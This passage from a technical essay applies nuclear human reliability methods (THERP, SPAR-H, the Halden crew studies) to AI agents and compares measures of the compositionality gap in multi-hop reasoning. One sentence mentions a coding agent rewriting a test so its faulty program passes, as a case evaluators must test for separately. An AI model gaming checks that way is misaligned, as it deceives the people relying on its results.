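In the example, suppose a second operator inspects the valves and doors afterwards. If the two people's errors were independent, the inspector would miss a mistake 10% of the time, and the failure rate would fall from 3.8% to 0.4%. But the inspector may have the same training and the same wrong idea of the plant's condition. With high dependence, the chance of missing the mistake is (1 + 0.1)/2 = 55%, and the job still fails 2.1% of the time. Assuming high dependence instead of independence raises the estimated failure rate about fivefold, a larger change than the doubling for stress.

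SPAR-H, a later and quicker method, needs fewer judgements about detail because the analyst starts from standard error rates for diagnosis and action instead of assigning a separate probability to every switch and valve. Under NRC guidance, the analyst classifies the event as diagnosis, action or both, rates the performance shaping factors, adjusts the error probability accordingly, accounts for dependence and then applies a minimum value. Other people can easily retrace the arithmetic, but it is harder to see why an analyst rated a factor such as complexity as high.

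### Predictions against simulator crews

The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) compared the predictions of 13 analyst teams with the performance of 14 licensed crews in a full-scale control-room simulator at Halden, Norway. Each crew faced an easy and a complex version of two kinds of accident: a ruptured tube in a steam generator and a loss of the water supply to the steam generators. The organisers defined 15 events in which a crew could fail, and the teams submitted 14 analyses, using methods that included SPAR-H and several related to THERP. Neither the crews nor the analysts knew the answers in advance. The staff who scored the crews had not seen the predictions, and the group that assessed the predictions had not seen the scores.

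Even without the highest and lowest estimate for each event, the teams' predicted error probabilities differed by as much as a factor of 100 for the tube rupture and by a factor of ten or slightly more for the loss of water. No method consistently overestimated or underestimated the probabilities, so picking a "conservative" method would not have protected a plant from underestimates.

The teams did better at ranking events by difficulty. Taken together, their estimates put the four hardest tube-rupture events in the right order, although many individual analyses did not. The study provided little evidence about the accuracy of the low estimates, because if none of ten crews fails, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.02% and 17%.

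The clearest errors were on the hardest events, where many teams predicted far too few failures. One team using ASEP gave a 2.5% chance of failure for an event in which every crew failed. The team had assumed that any crew that opened the right emergency procedure would have diagnosed the problem correctly, so it counted only errors in carrying out the steps. This in effect left diagnosis off the list of components, and no correction to the remaining steps for stress or dependence could have made up for the omission.

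The complex loss-of-water accident shows what the missing component could involve. The crews had to start emergency cooling, known as bleed and feed, before the steam generators ran dry. The procedure called for this when the water level in two of the three generators fell below 12%, but two of the three level gauges had failed and would never show it. Seven of ten crews started too late. Most were busy trying to restore the water supply, as the same procedure required, and some noticed that the gauges looked wrong. Two of the three crews that met the deadline did so by accident, because they had let the reactor pressure rise and high pressure was a separate signal to start the emergency cooling. A forecast built from the accuracy of each written step would have missed the main cause of the late starts and the accidental way that most of the successful crews met the deadline.

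The way most teams modelled dependence caused an error in the other direction. The seven late crews could still prevent damage to the reactor core by starting the emergency cooling after the generators had dried out. Most teams used THERP's dependence model, reasoned that a crew that had failed once would probably fail again, and gave high error probabilities. All seven crews succeeded. By then the gauge readings had flattened at different levels, which made the fault easier to recognise, and the crews no longer had the competing job of restoring the water supply. The NRC concluded that analysts should focus more on new information and less on fixed features such as whether the same crew is involved. The NRC's later guidance, IDHEAS-DEP, moves in this direction by treating dependence as a change in the context of the second task.

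Almost every method in the Halden study had only one team using it, so the study could not separate weak methods from weak analysts. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a follow-up in which two teams used each of four methods and a ninth team used a hybrid. The teams could visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the trainers. Four crews from the same American plant then worked through the scenarios in its training simulator. All four failed the hardest event, three failed the next hardest, and none failed the two easier ones.

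Estimates from two teams using the same method were usually within a factor of ten of each other, though SPAR-H was less consistent than the other three methods. Liao and colleagues trace much of the remaining spread to decisions the methods leave open, such as how finely to divide the task, how much time a step takes and whether to give credit for recovery. Many teams again underestimated the hardest event, some because they relied on what plant staff told them in interviews. Most ranked the events correctly, apart from some confusion between the two hardest. Because at most four crews faced each event, the study is better evidence about disagreement between analysts than about the accuracy of any particular probability.

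Both studies tested whole methods as analysts applied them, so they do not isolate the effect of the multiplication. They suggest that the largest errors came from the inputs, particularly the list of steps and the analysts' judgement of conditions.

### An AI system as the operator

Most published work that combines AI with human reliability analysis keeps a person as the operator. *KRAIL* uses a language model to help an analyst estimate basic error probabilities. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) covers both AI that updates error estimates as conditions change and language models that simulate human behaviour. Treating the AI system itself as the operator is mainly a proposal, and it seems not to have had a blind trial comparable to the one at Halden.

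The error rate in a standalone test roughly corresponds to a nominal error probability, but the test removes the rest of the job, while THERP's tables describe a step as part of ordinary work at an ordinary plant. For the office assistant with the fuel spreadsheet, a closer equivalent would be its rate of conversion errors in simple, typical spreadsheet jobs.

Performance shaping factors carry over fairly well to models. A long prompt, several competing instructions, an unfamiliar tool or a tight limit on reply length could all raise a model's error rate, much as stress or time pressure does for people. An evaluator can also measure these effects by running the same component with and without the complication, whereas a THERP analyst often has to rely on judgment. But multiplying error rates works badly when errors are common. In the earlier example, the assistant's conversion errors rose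 from 10% alone to 28% in real jobs, a factor of 2.8. Multiplying a 40% error rate by that factor gives an impossible 112%. Multiplying the odds of an error avoids this problem. In the example, the odds rose from 10:90 to 28:72, a factor of 3.5, which would take a 40% error rate to 70%. Only testing can show whether a factor measured on one component holds for another.

Dependence also has a close counterpart, but THERP's levels may not fit it. In the side experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, separate copies of Mistral Small both failed on 83 to 85% of the missions where at least one failed. If both copies fail equally often, each fails on about 91% of the missions the other fails. For a model that fails 39% of the time, as Mistral Small did when it went first in the handoffs, THERP's "high" level would predict 70%. The 91% figure lies between "high" and "complete", which are adjacent levels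 in the handbook. This is one fairly small model on one set of tasks, so it would be a mistake to replace THERP's constants with this figure, but an evaluator can measure the dependence by running the pair.

A model's errors can likewise be recovered through a software test, a second model or a person who reviews the output. The late crews at Halden recovered after seeing new evidence on their instruments. An agent that receives an error message also has new evidence, whereas one that only rereads its own answer does not. It would be reasonable to expect more recovery after an error message than after rereading, and to estimate the two rates separately.

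THERP, as Bell and Swain describe it, also excludes sabotage and assumes that staff do what they believe is best for the plant. The slips in the handbook's tables don't include behaviour such as a coding agent rewriting a test so that its faulty program passes. An evaluator who wants to cover such behaviour has to test for it separately.

The analogy also fails in other ways because models change quickly and can be copied. A table of human error probabilities pools many operators and can stay in use for decades, since people read dials today much as they did in 1983. A table for an AI model describes one version, which the provider may replace within months. The large variation between Halden's crews has no exact equivalent either. Operators each have somewhat different weaknesses, but all copies of a model share the same ones, and their runs differ only through chance and circumstances.

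AI systems, however, are easy to test repeatedly. With 14 crews and no failures, the Halden analysts could conclude only that the failure rate was probably between 0.01% and 13%. The same calculation for 1,000 runs of an AI agent without a failure gives an upper limit of about 0.2%. Nuclear analysts estimate the chance of failure from individual steps largely because they cannot stage an accident a thousand times. AI evaluators often can run the whole task that many times, and then they need the component calculation mainly for combinations that nobody has tested.

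## The compositionality gap and other measures of a shortfall

There are several ways to compare a model's score on a whole task with its scores on the parts, and they can give conflicting results. The best-known measure is the compositionality gap, from the 2022 paper *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* by Press, Zhang and colleagues. It is the share of composite questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those whose component questions it answers correctly on their own. The paper found that GPT-3 models often answered two factual questions correctly but missed the question that combined them.

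Another measure keeps the same numerator but divides by all the cases tested, and the two are easy to confuse. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) defines the gap as the proportion of examples with both steps right and the combination wrong, which reads like a share of all examples. But the paper's chart of the gap divides by only the examples with every step right.

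Other studies compare composite accuracy with the product baseline. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the baseline from composite accuracy and calls the result the reasoning gap, so a shortfall is negative. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides composite accuracy by the baseline, so a ratio below 1 means a shortfall.

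Let N be the number of items, each consisting of a composite and its components. Let J be the number of items with every component right alone, and F the number of those J items with the composite wrong. For two components with standalone accuracies p_1 and p_2, the measures are:

compositionality gap = F / J

share of all items = F / N

difference = composite accuracy − p_1 × p_2

ratio = composite accuracy / (p_1 × p_2)

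### The same accuracies with different gaps

On a hypothetical test of 100 items, a model gets each of two components right 80 times. In the first case, it gets both components right on 64 items, and it gets the composite right on 40 of these and on 5 of the other 36. In the second case, it gets both components right on 75 items, and it gets the composite right on 45 of these and on none of the other 25. Composite accuracy is 45% in both cases.

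| Measure | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| Compositionality gap | 24/64 = 37.5% | 30/75 = 40% |
| Share of all items with correct parts and a wrong whole | 24/100 = 24% | 30/100 = 30% |
| Composite accuracy minus product baseline | 45 − 64 = −19 points | 45 − 64 = −19 points |
| Composite accuracy divided by product baseline | 45/64 = 0.70 | 45/64 = 0.70 |

The comparisons with the product baseline come out the same because they use only the three accuracies. The gap also depends on which items the errors fall on. The component errors overlap more in case two, so the model has more chances to combine two correct results, and it wastes a slightly larger share of them. An identity links the quantities:

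composite accuracy = j × (1 − gap) + s,

where j is the share of items with every component right, and s is the share with the composite right even though a component was wrong. Case one gives 0.64 × 0.625 + 0.05 = 0.45, and case two gives 0.75 × 0.60 + 0 = 0.45.

The choice of denominator also matters in real data. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counts the mathematics problems on which a model solves each intermediate step separately but never the full problem, even when the prompt supplies an outline and the answers to the steps. Two of the models tested, Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.3-70B, each fail this way on 171 of 354 problems, or 48%. But Qwen solves all the steps separately on 306 problems and Llama on only 268, so the failure rates among those problems are 56% for Qwen and 64% for Llama.

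### Similar names for other quantities

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports the complement of the gap, the success rate among questions with both parts right. This would be 62.5% in case one and 60% in case two. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) subtracts composite accuracy from the observed rate of getting every part right. Its "compositional integration gap" would be 19 points in case one and 30 in case two.

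*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the compositionality gap as the drop from accuracy on single facts to accuracy on questions that chain them. By this definition, the gap would be 35 points in both cases. The gap is a poor measure of composition, because a model with 80% accuracy on single facts and independent errors would still drop 16 points, to 64%, on questions that chain two facts, even if it combined its results perfectly.

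*CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) divides by the number of failed composites, which gives 24/55 = 44% and 30/55 = 55%. This figure tends to rise as the components improve, even if the model gets no worse at combining them. Once a model solves every component alone, as the strongest model did with single bugs, the figure is 100% even if the model fails only one composite.

*A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025), a study of puzzles whose answers are grids of cells, uses the name more loosely. It reports a "compositional gap" on tasks where a model gets over 80% of cells right but under 10% of whole grids, a condition that 210 of 302 tasks meet. This threshold can't distinguish a failure to combine skills from an accumulation of small errors, because the product rule alone could produce the same pattern. With independent errors and 95% accuracy per cell, a model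 would get a whole 100-cell grid right 0.6% of the time.

### Which measure to use

A forecaster who used the product rule needs to compare the measured accuracy with the product baseline, since the baseline was the forecast. The difference gives the size of the error in jobs. For example, a firm that planned on 64 finished jobs in 100 but gets 45 is 19 short. The ratio of measured accuracy to baseline is more useful across tasks of different difficulty, because an accuracy of 1% against a baseline of 20% is also a 19-point shortfall but a far worse forecast in relative terms. The ratio becomes erratic when the baseline is low. With a baseline of 4%, a test of 100 items gives a ratio of 0.5 for two successes and 1.5 for six.

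The compositionality gap is the first measure to use for testing whether composition itself fails, because it leaves out items where the model lacked a component. Composition failures as a share of all items then measure how much composite accuracy could improve. If the model combined correct results every time, and nothing else changed, composite accuracy would rise by 24 points in case one, to 69%, and by 30 points in case two, to 75%.

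None of these figures shows where in the composite the error occurred. Hosseini and colleagues add two checks for pairs of problems in which the second uses the first one's answer. They compare accuracy on the first problem when it is posed alone and when it is part of the pair, and any drop must come from the presence of the second problem. They also compare accuracy on the second problem when it is posed alone and when it follows a correct answer to the first.

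### A positive gap with an accurate forecast

A model can have a large compositionality gap even when the product rule predicts its composite accuracy exactly. This can happen under positive dependence, when the component errors overlap and both components are right on more items than the product rule assumes. For example, if the rule predicts 64% on 100 items, both components are right on 75, and the composite is right on 64 of those, the forecast is correct but the gap is 11/75, or 15%. The 11 failures of composition offset the 11 extra items on which both components were right. *CodeWalk* has a real example, in which a small model repairing two bugs at once achieved 17.5%, close to the product rule's prediction of 19%, yet some of its failures were on bugs that it had fixed individually.

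Random variation can produce a gap even when composition never fails. Suppose a model gets each of two components right on 80% of attempts, whatever the item, and always combines correct results correctly. It completes 64% of composites, as forecast. But the evaluator tests the components in separate runs, and a component the model got right in its own run may come out wrong inside the composite. The model therefore still completes only 64% of the composites for which it got both components right separately, so the measured gap is 36%.

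Yu, Xing and colleagues try to remove this problem by counting an item only if the model answers the sub-questions correctly and also gets each fact right under several wordings. Without the check on wordings, the measured failure rate was 2.5 to 9.8 points higher, depending on the model. They ran the models at temperature zero, so the check screened out sensitivity to wording rather than random draws. Stricter screening helps if a model knows some facts firmly and others shakily, but it would not help with the imaginary model above, whose accuracy is 80% on every item. It also shrinks the sample, and one model had only 11 items left on the longest chains.

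The opposite mismatch is also possible. If both components are right on 75 items and the composite is right on all 75, the gap is zero, but the product forecast is 11 points too low.

### Shortcuts and unequal samples

A model can answer a composite question correctly without knowing one of its components. In one of Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks, the model is given a product and must name the city where its maker is headquartered. For the Toyota Alphard, the maker and the city are both called Toyota, so a model could succeed by repeating a word from the question.

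The five extra items in case one are successes of this kind. They raise composite accuracy and so reduce the apparent shortfall from 24 points to 19, but they don't change the compositionality gap, which excludes items with an unknown part. Shortcuts on items with known parts lower the gap. If 10 of the 40 other successes in case one were also guesses, dropping them would raise the gap from 37.5% to 24/54, or 44%.

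*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) excludes guessable questions, which is right for a study of composition. A forecaster should keep them if the future tasks will offer the same shortcuts, because correct guesses still count toward accuracy.

The same study warns against comparing models on different sets of questions. Comparing their gaps can do this, because each model's gap is measured only on questions whose parts that model answers correctly. Suppose one model answers the parts of 50 easy questions correctly, and a second does so for the same 50 and for 50 hard ones. Both combine the parts correctly on 90% of the easy questions, and the second also does so on half of the hard ones. The first model's gap is 10% and the second's is 30%, although they do equally well on the easy questions. The study proposes comparing models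 only on questions whose parts all of them answer correctly.

### Several attempts and different token limits

Evaluators often score both component and composite tasks by pass@K, which counts a task as solved if any of K attempts succeeds. Liu and colleagues prove that this lowers the composite score relative to the product baseline even when composition is perfect and errors are independent. Their example has two components, each solved half the time, and two attempts. The chance of solving each component at least once is 75%, so the product is 56%. A composite attempt succeeds only if it gets both components right, which happens 25% of the time, so the chance of at least one success in two attempts is 44%. The product is higher because it also counts cases where one attempt solves only the first component and the other solves only the second.

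Allowing more attempts can widen the difference between composite accuracy and the product of the component accuracies. If a model has a single-attempt accuracy of 25% on each of two components, it solves each component at least once in eight attempts 90% of the time. The product is 81%, but eight attempts at the composite succeed only 40% of the time. If the evaluator allows eight attempts at each component but one at the composite, the figures are 81% and 6%. With K attempts at each task, the ratio of composite accuracy to the product approaches 1/K for very hard components, or one eighth with eight attempts.

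Wang and colleagues count a step or a full problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds. When they required five successes on the full problem instead of one, the share of problems that one model failed at every level of help rose from 53% to 81%. Single-attempt accuracies mostly avoid this dependence on the number of successes required.

A token limit on each reply can also favour the parts, even when it is the same for the parts and the whole, because the whole needs more writing. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a model that answers two problems in one reply has 10,240 tokens for both, while a model that solves them in stages gets 10,240 for each. When Wang and colleagues raised their limit from 4,096 tokens to 16,384, the number of full problems DeepSeek-V3.1 solved without help rose from 85 to 143, while the number on which it solved every step barely changed, from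 256 to 264. At the lower limit, in a sample of 50 problems, 54% of its unaided attempts ran out of tokens before giving a final answer.

An evaluator studying composition should set the limit on reply length high enough that it rarely cuts off a reply, but should apply the limit users will have when forecasting performance in use.

### Grading errors and selected problems

Grading errors can bias the measures in opposite directions. Suppose a model never makes a mistake, but the grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers at random. Each of two components then scores 95%, so the product baseline is about 90%. The composite also scores 95%, because it has only one final answer to grade. The model seems to do better than the baseline predicts, but it also has a compositionality gap of 5%, caused entirely by the grader.

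Grading errors can greatly inflate the number of apparent composition failures. Wang and colleagues graded answers with software that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. A language model then reviewed the apparent composition failures and attributed 22 to 29% of each model's to grading or formatting errors. Removing these lowered the share of all problems counted as composition failures from 33–48% to 24–37%. Two of the authors also audited problems by hand, but five of 18 that they labelled genuine composition failures turned out to have faulty reference answers.

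The choice of problems can also create a shortfall. Wang and colleagues built their set by keeping problems where Qwen3-8B-Base failed the full problem in all eight attempts but solved each step at least once. The model's gap on that first pass was therefore 100% by construction. Some of those failures were due to chance. A model that solves a problem on 10% of attempts has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row, and a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight. When the team reran the model with the same token limit, it solved 64 of the 354 problems without help. Corrections to some reference answers between the two runs may explain part of the change.

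A set like this is useful for comparing how different models fail, although the comparison may be unfair to the model used for screening. Wang and colleagues got similar rankings when they repeated the screening with each of their six models, but they screened only the 354 problems that Qwen had already selected. The overall failure rates depend heavily on the source of the problems. A similar screen, which used a related model to select problems it failed without help, kept 7% of one standard set of competition problems and 63% of a harder one. An evaluator who wants to measure the product rule's error on ordinary work has to choose the tasks before seeing which ones the model fails.

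## Questions that chain two or more facts

Researchers first measured the compositionality gap on factual questions, which remain the simplest test of whether a model can use one result to find the next. Answering "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" takes two lookups, or hops, first from the song to Stevie Wonder and then from him to his mother. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, the answer to the first hop and the subject of the second, and the question never names him. The example comes from *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, in which Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for signs that models identify the bridge entity internally.

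An evaluator can ask about each hop separately and multiply the accuracies to get a baseline for the full question. But if the model replies to the full question with only a name, the evaluator can't tell how accurate it was on each hop when answering it. Many of the studies also don't let the model write out its reasoning, because they test what the network can do internally, so their results don't carry over to models that may write out their steps.

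### The gap in older and larger models

Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family in 2022 on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. When a model knew both facts, it still got the combined question wrong roughly 40% of the time. Larger models knew more facts and answered more two-hop questions, but this failure rate was about the same for small and large models. Having the models write out their reasoning lowered the failure rate, especially when the prompt led them to pose and answer their own follow-up questions first.

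Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap narrowed somewhat with size in later models. It fell from 72% to 39% between the smallest and largest Llama 3 models, and from 74% to 49% in the OLMo 2 family. It did not fall between Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned version with 405 billion. These figures pool four tasks, one of them arithmetic, with 100 examples each. The prompts showed ten pairs of inputs and outputs without stating the relation between them, so a model given a book and a year had to work out that the year was when the author was born. A two-step relation is probably harder to infer from examples than a single step, which would widen the gap.

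The gap is larger for chains of three or four facts than for chains of two. Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Layer-Order Inversion*, 2026) sorted questions by whether a model could recall every fact involved. From their counts, Llama 3 8B missed 41% of the two-hop questions whose facts it could recall, and 59% of both the three-hop and the four-hop questions. The older GPT-J missed 56% of the two-hop questions, 73% of the three-hop and 81% of the four-hop.

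These gaps grow more slowly than simple multiplication would suggest. A three-hop question has two joins between facts, and a four-hop question has three. If each join failed independently 41% of the time, Llama would miss 65% of three-hop questions and 79% of four-hop ones. One likely reason is selection, because a question whose four facts a small model knows is probably about famous people and places. Another is that the model sometimes reaches the answer without making the joins.

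### Right answers without the bridge

If a model's training data includes a page that names the mother of the singer of "Superstition", the model can recall the answer in one step. It may also guess. For example, when asked for the official language of the country where a landmark stands, a model that has no information about the landmark can answer "English" and will often be right.

The researchers who used the "Superstition" example later built a set of questions meant to exclude both kinds of shortcut, in the same study that proposed comparing models only on questions whose parts all of them know. They left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data, and questions that models could guess. On the remaining questions, the best models combined the two facts about 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5% of the time when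 it was a year. The compositionality gap was therefore about 20% for countries and 95% for years. A forecaster who measured the gap on one kind of question could be badly wrong about the other, even if accuracy on the single facts was identical.

For questions about supplied documents, an evaluator can check for shortcuts directly by removing a document. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, discarded every question that their models could answer with one of the necessary documents missing. Even so, in about 10% of the cases where Google's Gemma 3 27B answered an English two-hop question correctly, it failed the separate first-step question about the bridge entity. With documents in other languages, this share reached 33% for questions in Chinese.

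Failing a component test doesn't prove that a correct composite answer came from a shortcut. When the model failed the component test but answered the composite question correctly, the document with the bridge entity still contributed at least a third of the measured influence on the answer, and accuracy fell sharply when the team added other documents on similar topics. The model was evidently using the document with the bridge entity, though it could not name that entity when asked. The product rule leaves out such composite successes.

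### Teaching a model invented facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out memorised answers by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, which means they took finished models and trained them further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were statements about fictional people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born.

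The experiment used 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, to show the models what kind of inference was wanted. For the other 243, the models saw only the single facts, in 30 wordings each. The models recalled these facts perfectly, so the product baseline was about 100%. When they could write out the steps, they answered most of the held-out two-hop questions. Without written reasoning, their accuracy was no better than chance, and the two open models gave the right city about the same probability as a city picked at random from the other answers.

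However, Llama 3 8B could answer some of the questions without written reasoning when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. The same-document result is hard to interpret, because a model that reads about Russ and Showing in one document may simply learn to associate them.

The clearest evidence of real composition came from questions that combined an invented fact with a natural one. For example, the team taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. No document could have linked the person to the answer. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model got the invented fact right more than 99% of the time and the natural one about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly.

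The product baseline is about 64%, and dependence between the hops cannot explain the shortfall. With accuracies of 99% and 65% on the two facts, the model must have known both in between 64% and 65% of cases. It therefore failed to combine them in at least two thirds of those cases. Single-fact scores were also a poor guide to composite accuracy across the two experiments, since the invented pairs had higher component accuracy, with recall at 100%, but lower composite accuracy.

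### Why the second lookup fails

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer can use what the layers below it have computed. Models seem to store many facts in a few neighbouring layers. To answer a two-hop question in one pass through the stack, a model has to identify the bridge entity in a layer below the one that holds the second fact. If it identifies the singer as Stevie Wonder only in layer 20, but the fact about his mother is in layer 10, it can't retrieve that fact because layer 10 has already run.

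Some experimental evidence supports this account. Khandelwal and Pavlick describe work in which Biran and colleagues copied the internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one and ran the model on from there. This gave the bridge entity another chance to reach the layers that store the next fact, and it corrected some wrong answers.

Getting the order right is not enough, however. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were spread evenly across the layers, they would be in the right order about half the time, so a model whose only problem was order should answer about 50% of two-hop questions. They then forced the order by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones. Accuracy stayed at chance, as it did when they rewarded the model during training for representing the bridge entity in a middle layer. They suspect that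 the network represents Hay differently when Hay is the answer to a question than when Hay is the subject, and that it can't use the first representation to look up the second fact.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a similar mismatch in small networks trained from scratch. Their artificial world had 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts linking them. The training data included every fact on its own, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a two-hop question.

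After long training, the network reliably answered new two-hop questions if the second fact was practised, even when the first was not. If the second fact was unpractised, accuracy stayed near chance. According to Zhang and colleagues, the lower layers find the answer to a single-fact question, and the upper layers only turn it into an output. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up an unpractised fact from a bridge entity, which the second hop requires.

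This makes composite accuracy hard to forecast from component scores. Every fact in the experiment had a standalone accuracy of about 100%, but composite accuracy was close to either 100% or zero, depending on whether the second fact had appeared in two-hop questions during training. An outside evaluator usually has no access to the training data, so they cannot tell which facts had appeared in such questions.

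Accuracy improved when the team built a looped network, which runs its data through the same layers twice. On questions with an unpractised second fact, it rose to 97% if the first fact was practised and 84% if it wasn't. On real facts from Wikidata in ordinary language, the corresponding figures were 79% and 66%. It isn't clear how far this holds in realistic training. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained networks to predict every token of their text, as language models do, and asked questions whose bridge entity had appeared in no two-hop training example. Both a standard network and a looped one answered almost none of them. A design that passed the bridge entity to the second loop as an ordinary input token could answer nearly all of them, but only if it was trained on the answers alone. When it was trained on every token, its accuracy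 rose and then declined, although it still recalled both facts.

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small networks to answer questions with two, three and four hops without writing out intermediate steps. The number of layers needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, and the amount of training data needed grew exponentially.

Models don't always go through the bridge entity. When Khandelwal and Pavlick looked inside Llama 3 3B as it turned a word into the Spanish for its opposite, they could read off the English opposite in the middle layers. When it went from a film to its director's year of birth, they found no trace of the director, even for correct answers. Across tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to how strongly the bridge entity showed up. Liu and colleagues found that on four-hop questions, but not two-hop ones,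 the final answer could become readable in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity. They think models recall many associated facts at once and then pick among them, rather than looking up one fact after another. Their questions allowed shortcuts, so the early answers may partly reflect memorised associations.

### Recent models without written reasoning

In tests in January 2026, Greenblatt found that recent models were much better at latent reasoning. The models had to immediately answer questions based on real facts, such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death?" Each type of question had enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%.

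| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The figures for the two newer models were measured with filler tokens, which are meaningless text added after the question, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. Filler lets the network compute at more positions without writing anything about the problem. Without filler, Gemini answered 46% of two-hop questions and 18% of three-hop questions correctly. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) confirms that filler helps recent models on several tasks, although accuracy falls when the filler gets very long. Earlier commercial models did not benefit from filler.

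Gemini's three-hop score is close to what a constant success rate per join would give. If each join succeeds 60% of the time, both joins in a three-hop question succeed 36% of the time, and Gemini scored 34%. A forecaster who fitted this rule to two and three hops would have predicted about 22% on four-hop questions, but every model scored at or near chance on those.

The same tests allow a product baseline for one model, Claude Opus 4.5, which got 99.7% of the single facts right. If that rate holds without written reasoning, the baseline for two-hop questions is over 99%. Without written reasoning, the model scored below Opus 4's 31% on those questions, so that baseline was about 70 points too high. With written reasoning, it got 96.8% of all the questions right, close to what the product rule predicts.

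The Gemini results call for caution because the model's reasoning cannot be switched off. Greenblatt had to begin the model's reply for it and mark as wrong any response that came back with reasoning, but some hidden reasoning could have gone unreported. He put the chance that this seriously inflated the scores at a little under 10%. The questions also came from a small number of templates, and scores depended on the choice of facts, with Opus 4's score rising from 31% to 52% on a set of better-known ones.

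GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later in 2026, can go further. An informal comparison tested it against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 hand-written questions. Each model gave 540 replies, all without reasoning tokens, and Astra was at least as accurate on every question. In one group of questions, the model had to count the letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, then name the element with that atomic number. These questions identified Belgrade in increasingly roundabout ways.

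| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Adding the step from Einstein to his birthplace lowered accuracy from 62% to 20%. Astra almost certainly knows where Einstein was born, so the product rule would predict no loss. The 20% figure comes from only 20 attempts, but chance is unlikely to account for so large a drop. Adding the step from Ulm to the Danube lowered accuracy by eight points, which could be chance with 50 attempts at each question. Astra reportedly has a looped design, which would fit the results of Zhang and colleagues, though OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence in general.

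Much smaller models struggle even when all the facts are in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) gave models a few sentences stating three people's birth years and that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The question asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing scores 33%. The best models, with 8 billion parameters and no training beyond text prediction, reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of that advantage. In Greenblatt's tests, when the prompt contained tables of the facts and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 scored perfectly on two and three hops and over 75% on four. For a frontier model, then, much of the difficulty is retrieving facts from memory in sequence.

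### Errors made alone and errors passed along

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on individual steps. It has 967 four-hop questions, with a checked answer for every step. One question asks which political party was founded in the home country of the author of the play *Candida*, *n* years before 1968, where *n* is the number of three-person committees that seven people can form. The model has to find George Bernard Shaw, then Ireland, then 35, and finally Fine Gael. In the main test, the model chose from four options both for each step and for the whole question.

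Multiplying the step accuracies gives a baseline for each model, shown here with and without chain of thought.

| Model | Product of step accuracies | Whole question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct answer | 41.7% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct answer | 47.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, direct answer | 44.5% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4, chain of thought | 66.2% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, chain of thought | 67.1% | 73.1% |
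| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, chain of thought | 65.4% | 72.6% |

Guessing is part of the reason all six results are above the baseline, which looks like the opposite of a compositionality gap. A model that knows nothing scores 25% on the whole question by guessing, but multiplying 25% across four steps gives a baseline of 0.4%. If a model guesses evenly among the options whenever it doesn't know a step, a step accuracy of p means it knows the answer (p − 0.25)/0.75 of the time. Multiplying those values for the four steps, and adding a quarter of the remainder for lucky guesses on the whole question, gives 47%, 52% and 49% for the direct answers and 67% or 68% with chain of thought. The actual scores are all within six percentage points of these figures.

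The forecast is good on average, but even when a model got all four steps of a question right, its direct answer was correct only about 60% of the time, averaged across models. The compositionality gap was therefore about 40%. Correct answers to questions with a missed step, some of them lucky guesses, offset these failures in the overall accuracy.

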